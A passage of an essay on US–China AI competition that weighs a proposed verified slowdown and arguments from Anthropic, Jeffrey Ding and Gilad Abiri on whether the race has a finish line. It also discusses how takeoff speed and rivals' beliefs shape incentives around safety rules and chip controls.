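For these reasons, some researchers would rather slow both sides than lengthen one side's lead. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. The slowdown would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year. Verification matters because a secret project could gain a large lead in a few months of takeoff.

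### Is there a finish line?

All of this assumes that being first is worth a great deal. Even Anthropic has doubts about that. It writes that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, and it expects a continuing contest in which adoption and exports also matter. But it also says the lead can only be secured within a limited period, which in practice is close to a deadline.

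The political scientist Jeffrey Ding rejects the deadline too. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he notes that Amodei had earlier predicted transformative AI for 2026–27. He disputes Anthropic's claim that armies could put new AI capabilities into use within weeks. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also doesn't expect China to adopt AI faster than the United States, since Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

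If AI takes ten years to affect national power, a six-month setback is only a twentieth of that period. The slower effects of chip controls, such as a stronger Chinese chip industry, then matter more. Ding adds that tighter controls could make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety, and he doubts that a large American lead is safer. He cites a finding by Armstrong and his co-authors that when teams know only their own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk if capability matters enough relative to safety.

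The weak point in Ding's comparison of AI with electricity is that AI might help to improve itself, which electricity did not do. He accepts this, but points to an OpenAI experiment in which AI wrote all the code for a product and, for a time, the three engineers spent every Friday cleaning up its code. This is good evidence that companies and armies will need time to reorganise, but weaker evidence about a takeoff, which could happen inside a few data centres before the rest of the economy had adjusted. Some uses of AI also spread quickly. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model helped Firefox fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

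The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that even if countries are competing, dropping safety rules would not help them win, because AI capabilities spread too quickly for a lead to last. He cites the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. A country that gave up safety rules for speed would therefore permanently lose their protection in exchange for a lead that lasted only months.

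During takeoff, though, even the few months needed to close a 2% gap could matter. Abiri's argument is strongest if copying stays easy. If laboratories learn to keep their models secret, leads will last longer, and governments will find it harder to tell how far behind they are.

The dispute about the finish line also affects how rivals behave, because *e* depends on what they believe. If leaders in Washington and Beijing think that second place means permanent subordination, they have reason to cut back on safety and consider sabotage, even if Ding is right that the effects of AI will take decades. If they expect a long contest with many chances to recover, a one-sided shock gives the loser less reason to panic.
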